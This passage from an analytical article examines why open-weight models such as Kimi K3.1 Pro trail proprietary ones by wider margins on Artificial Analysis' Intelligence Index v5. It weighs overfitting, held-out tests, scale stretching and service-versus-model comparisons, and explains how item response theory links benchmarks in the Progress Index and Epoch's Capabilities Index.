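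People who used the model did notice an improvement. 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) reports results from Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which users gave agents long tasks of their own. Its main measure, a net improvement rate, was 5.1% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 0.9% for Kimi K3. The measure for running commands reliably rose from −4.5% to 7.9%, but the one for tasks that users confirmed as completed barely moved, from 3.8% to 3.9%. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall. That is well below its fourth place on version 4.3 of the index, though the two rankings may not count the same models and effort settings.

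### Public and held-out coding tasks

A comparison by Amazon (2026) comes closer to a direct check for overfitting. When Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it tested several models on DeepSWE, a widely used coding test, and on FMR-Bench, a set of software tasks from its businesses that it keeps out of training data.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | FMR-Bench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
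| Claude Opus 5.5 | Proprietary | 71.3 | 85.3 | +14.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | 71.2 | 80.8 | +9.6 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 | −8.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 69.2 | 55.3 | −13.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 | −19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | 60.1 | 40.8 | −19.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 69.5 | 44.3 | −25.2 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 5.5 by almost 7 points on DeepSWE and trailed it by almost 27 on the held-out tasks. Overfitting could explain this reversal, but Claude Opus 4.8, an older proprietary model, dropped exactly as many points as Kimi K3.1 Pro between the two sets of tasks, and GPT-5.5 dropped 14. The held-out tasks separate the two newest proprietary models from all the others, perhaps because the tasks require abilities only those two have.

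Amazon also has an interest in the result, since its tasks put Ergo ahead of every other open-weight model. The two sets differ in subject and probably in difficulty, so the comparison can't show how much of Kimi K3.1 Pro's DeepSWE score comes from familiarity with that kind of test.

### Are long agentic tasks the problem?

Version 5 gives more weight to agentic tasks, but the breakdown doesn't support this as a general explanation for the wider gap. The five agentic tests make up 60% of the index and contribute about 7 of the 12 points, roughly in proportion to their weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead on two of them.

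Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 67% on the general Terminal-Bench test and 34% on the scientific one. Both tests use the same harness and marking rule, so the lower score seems to come from the science or the longer tasks, not from agentic work in general.

The weakness in science is well established, because three testers with different interests found almost the same gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro:

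| Tester | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 59% | 34% | 25 |
| Moonshot | 63.3% | 38.1% | 25.2 |
| Amazon | 61.2% | 35.7% | 25.5 |

Moonshot's own figure is especially convincing because the company had an incentive to make its model look good. The gap is also recent. Claude Opus 5 led this test in August with 30%, which is less than Kimi K3.1 Pro scored in October. Amazon measured only 9% for Claude Opus 4.8. On scientific work, Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind the newest proprietary models but ahead of those from the summer.

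The FrontierCode results are similar. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored almost the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna, and DeepSeek's open-weight model beat all three. The gap on this test is between the best Anthropic and OpenAI models and the rest, including Google's at the time.

### How dropping easy problems stretches the scale

Part of the increase is arithmetic. The index leaves out the 30 easiest of CritPt v2's 70 problems. If two models both solve those 30, the number of problems between them stays the same but the total gets smaller:

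Gap on the subset = gap on the full set × 70 / 40

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the subset, or 24.4 problems on average, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, or 18. If both also solved the other 30 problems, they would score 54.4 and 48 out of 70, or 78% and 69%. The gap would then be 9 percentage points on the full set, compared with 16 on the subset. At a weight of 10%, the selection alone would add 0.7 index points to the gap.

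That calculation assumes Kimi K3.1 Pro solves all 30. If it solved only 27, the gap on the full set would be 13 points, and the selection would add less than 0.3 index points.

A gap in percentage points depends on which problems the test includes, so the change from 7 points on the old CritPt to 16 on the new one doesn't measure how far Kimi K3.1 Pro fell behind. The comparison is still valid without the easy problems, because the two models differ by the same number of problems either way, and a test must be hard enough to tell good models apart.

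Stretching can't explain the wider gap in the index as a whole, because a stretched scale keeps models in the same order. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon under version 4.3, but 11, 3 and 4 points behind them, respectively, under version 5.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The best test for overfitting would compare how much each model's score differs between matched public and private questions:

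Excess = (Kimi public − Kimi private) − (Opus public − Opus private)

The public sample of AA-Omniscience v1.1 would allow this check. If it has 600 questions, an excess below about 6 percentage points could be due to chance. The check would also provide little evidence about Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, where the gap is widest. Checking those would require writing new tasks and keeping them private.

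For Humanity's Last Exam, an easier check would be to give Kimi K3.1 Pro the questions whose published answers turned out to be wrong, and count how often it gives the same wrong answers. A model that had never seen the published answers would seldom make the same mistakes, unless they were common ones.

Artificial Analysis could publish results that would test the other explanations. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists the full CritPt v2 as a separate evaluation, so both models' scores on all 70 problems would show how much using the subset widens their gap. Their scores on SciCode and AA-LCR would show whether removing those two tests from the index helped either model. To find out whether Kimi K3.1 Pro struggles with the length or the science of the Terminal-Bench-Science tasks, a tester could divide them into shorter stages and give the model a correct starting point for each.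 If it then caught up, length would be the likely cause.

### Services compared with single models

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, objects to comparing open-weight models with proprietary ones. Customers use a proprietary model as a service, and its provider may route a request to one of several models without disclosing it, whereas an open-weight model is a single set of weights. On this view, the gap partly measures the difference between a whole system and one component. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so Delangue has an interest in the matter, but his objection has some basis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the index scored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems with fallbacks.

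A system can score higher than the model inside it. For example, one multi-agent system more than doubled Kimi K2.6's CritPt score. If a proprietary service did something similar internally, a fair comparison would be with a system built from open-weight models.

The reply is that customers buy the service, so its score measures what they get. Anthropic has disclosed that it routed Claude Fable 5's flagged questions to an older model, which probably lowered Fable 5's score. And Artificial Analysis first tested Kimi K3.1 Pro when it was available only through Moonshot's own service, so the 12-point gap is between two companies' services.

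This answers the objection for someone choosing a product, but less well for someone who wants to know how far open-weight research lags behind. Undisclosed routing could still raise a score, and outsiders can't rule that out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are now public, so a tester can at least run the model independently and check that it matches the service.

### Other estimates of the gap

Several analysts measure the gap in time instead of points. They take an open-weight model's score and look up when a proprietary model first reached it.

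| Estimate | Date (2026) | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dborin | June | Average over 18 tests from Artificial Analysis | Just under 5 months |
| Epoch AI, quoted by Mozilla | September | Epoch Capabilities Index | About 4 months (8 points on average) |
| Mozilla | September | Length of the tasks models can complete, from METR's data | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 4 November | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days |
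| Raschka | 3 December | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

Mozilla found that the length of tasks proprietary models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. With a 4.4-month lag, this means that at any moment the best proprietary model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using a separate scale on which Artificial Analysis compares models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on that scale, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so the lag behind the laboratories' internal models may be longer.

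*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and found that the open-weight lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the result, because the average lag over 18 separate tests had stayed flat. The wider gap in version 5 and Raschka's figure of 93 days both support that caution.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a trend on one set of tests can mislead, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era and a single set can't fairly measure models from all of them. As a test saturates, models behind the leaders catch up on it even if they are no closer on newer kinds of work. This may partly explain why the gap was only 3 points in October.

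A gap of 12 points can correspond to a lag of two or three months because the leading models improve quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 49 on version 5, and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out about ten weeks later, scores 65. At that pace, gaining 12 points takes less than two months.

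## Measuring progress when the tests keep changing

Each new version resets the scale, so the highest score on the Intelligence Index fell from 73 in late 2025 to 65 in November 2026, even though models had improved greatly. With version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, to track models across these resets. It uses a method from educational testing and assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability.

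### Why old scores don't carry over

Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 under version 4.3 in September and 50 under version 5 in October, partly because it earned only 3.9 of the 15 points available on FrontierCode, which was new to the index. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 in October, a gain of 9 points over Argon on version 5. Comparing Carbon's score with Argon's September score would understate that gain as 6 points.

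A fixed correction doesn't solve the problem, because the same change of tests lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 9 points and raised GPT-6 Astra's by 4. Retesting every old model would work, but a full run of version 4.3.2 with one leading model cost almost $9,000, and developers withdraw old models from service. The index has already lost at least one user over this. Globaia, whose online chart has followed the AI race since 2023, switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index in November because version 5 "re-scored only the newest models".

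### A separate index for progress

In June, Artificial Analysis presented the Intelligence Index as a measure for both "assessing model intelligence and tracking AI progress". In October it split these purposes between two indexes. The Intelligence Index now covers tasks that reflect how people use models today, and the Progress Index v1 tracks capability over time on one continuous scale.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. The company uses it to chart progress by country, compare open-weight with proprietary models, and show how the price of a given level of capability changes. The first findings based on it include Raschka's estimates of how many days open-weight models lag behind.

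The company's benchmarking methodology has no section on the Progress Index and doesn't give its equation, list of tests or margins of error. Epoch AI builds its own index with the same family of methods and publishes the details. Epoch's index is therefore the best available guide to how such a scale works, though the two indexes may differ in important ways.

The Artificial Analysis charts show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, so some of the progress over time may come from longer and more expensive reasoning. The cost chart groups models by their Progress Index score but gives the cost per Intelligence Index task. That cost changes with each new set of tests, so a chart that mixed versions could show a price rise caused only by the change in tests.

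### How item response theory links different tests

Item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together, so that a low mark on a hard exam can count for more than a high mark on an easy one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies this to AI models and whole benchmarks:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

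Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points.

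In a small example of the linking, model A took both an old test and a new one, while model B came out later and took only the new one.

| | Old test | New test | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | – | 50% | 50% |

The averages are equal, but model B did much better on the only test they share. To put both models on one scale, assume that each test has a slope of 1 and set the old test's difficulty to 0. Solving the equation for C − D gives:

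C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

1. Model A's 80% on the old test gives ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so its capability is 1.39.
2. Its 20% on the new test gives ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. The new test's difficulty is therefore 1.39 above model A's capability, or 2.77.
3. Model B's 50% on the new test means that its capability equals the test's difficulty, 2.77.
4. Model B would therefore be expected to score 1 / (1 + e^(−2.77)), or 94%, on the old test it never took.

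Model A links the two tests because it took both. Without such a model, model B's 50% could mean either that model B was very capable or that the new test was easy.

The answer also depends on the slopes. If the new test had a slope of 2, model B's expected score on the old test would be 89%, and with a slope of 0.5 it would be 98%. Three scores are too few to determine the slope, so a real index needs many models that have taken several of the same tests. Models released years apart may have no useful test in common, so they may have to be linked through a chain of other models and tests, along which errors can build up.

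Item response theory changes little when every model takes the same tests. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, used a simple version that leaves out the slope. On one dataset, the ability estimates from this version correlated at 0.99 with the models' average scores and ranked the models identically. Item response theory is therefore no better than an average for ranking models within version 5, but it can compare them with models that took only earlier versions.

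### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The table compares the ECI with what Artificial Analysis has said about the Progress Index.

| | Progress Index v1 | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Artificial Analysis' own evaluations | Scores on 41 benchmarks |
| Fixed points | – | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 |
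| Uncertainty | – | 90% credible interval |
| Models shown or included | Highest-scoring effort setting of each | Those with at least four scores between 10% and 90% |

Scores on the two scales cannot be compared with each other, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 on the Progress Index and Claude Fable 5.2's 174 on the ECI do not show which model is better. Even within the ECI, only differences between scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI chose the scale's two fixed points for convenience.

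Those differences allow comparisons that aren't possible with the Intelligence Index. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released about 14 months earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, released 15 months after GPT-5, scored another 24 points higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

Epoch AI recently began fitting the ECI with a Bayesian model, which produces many plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes instead of a single best set. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. For example, if one model ranks higher than another in 90% of the sets, the estimated probability that it is more capable is 90%.

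The estimates are least precise for models that have nearly mastered the available tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI and a very hard mathematics test from FrontierMath. A score of 50% puts a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, but a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. At 95%, the score rises with capability only about a fifth as fast as it does at 50%, so the same error in the score produces about five times the error in the capability estimate.

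A perfect score is a bigger problem because the equation would then require infinite capability. Epoch AI avoids this by treating 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. On ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4, a score of 99.9% by itself implies a capability of about 178, while 99% implies about 167. A model's other scores reduce this effect, and the rule about four mid-range scores excludes models with too little useful data.

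Globaia notes that Epoch AI refits its whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points. A linked scale avoids sudden resets like the one in October, but its past scores are still estimates.

### Does ability lie on one scale?

Both indexes assume that one number per model is enough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, says this "is of course not the case". The paper makes the assumption for simplicity and defends it on the grounds that the results agree with expert assessments and with earlier estimates of algorithmic progress.

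Gemini 4 Argon scores about 10 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA but about 16 lower on FrontierCode, and chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. This conflicts with the equation's assumption that the more capable model has the higher expected score on every test. Argon is better at routine office software and GPT-6 Astra is better at writing code, but placing both on a single scale means treating part of that difference as noise.

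Linking corrects for the difficulty of new tests but not for their subject. If Artificial Analysis added several more coding tests, GPT-6 Astra's estimated capability would probably rise relative to Argon's, even if the tests' difficulties were estimated perfectly. The meaning of "general capability" can likewise shift as the tests move from exam questions to agentic work.

Researchers can test the assumption by allowing for several kinds of ability and checking how many are needed to explain the data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) did this for 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused requests, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context. This doesn't refute the ECI, because safety behaviour may well vary in more ways than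 capability does. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analyses benchmarks question by question to identify which capabilities they measure. A similar analysis of the nine tests in version 5 would be more directly relevant.

Measuring the speed of progress is harder than ranking models because it depends on how far apart they are, so a stable ranking doesn't guarantee a reliable growth rate. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a linked scale to measure how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for quality. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the order of the models, with an agreement of 0.998. But it changed the estimated yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two thirds the size of the main estimate, which was a fall of 0.73.

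The same caution applies to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which found that the best ECI score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, which uses a different method, also supports the conclusion that progress accelerated, but its growth sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024.

Part of the disagreement may come from the units. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task length when the ECI was launched. If that relationship had continued to hold, steady gains on the ECI would appear as exponential growth in task length, and the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 would mean tasks about 28 times as long.

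### Stability against relevance

If an index keeps the same tests, its scores stay comparable over time, but the best models gradually cluster near the maximum score and become hard to distinguish. Replacing the tests separates these models again, but the new scores can't be compared with older ones.

Artificial Analysis at first held back changes to keep the index stable. Another reason to hold them back is that changing the tests during a run of launches can decide which new model appears to lead. When the company released version 4.2 in September, it promised more incremental releases, and version 4.3 followed three days later. Artificial Analysis had published its first results for GPT-6 Astra the day before version 4.2, so readers following that launch saw three versions of the index in five days.

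Two smaller revisions followed that month. According to Artificial Analysis's version history, version 4.3.1 replaced some of the AI judges and 4.3.2 changed how Elo ratings are fitted, so a model's result could change even though its tasks stayed the same. A September score is hard to interpret without the full version number.

The company could make such changes less disruptive by publishing old and new scores side by side for every model tested on both versions. The Artificial Analysis announcement of version 5 did this only for selected comparisons, such as the open-weight gap and the effect of effort settings. A complete list would show how much of a model's change in score came from the new tests, and outsiders could use it to build and check their own scale linking the two versions.

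Faster revision also leaves less time to decide what the new tests should measure. The day after version 5 came out, Lambert wrote, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing here means improving a model step by step against a chosen test. He grants that raising scores is expensive, but thinks it is better understood than building good tests. He also thinks people underrate how hard independent evaluation is.

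Item response theory can use models' scores to estimate how difficult FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science are, but it can't determine whether mergeable code and scientific workflows should make up 30% of the index.
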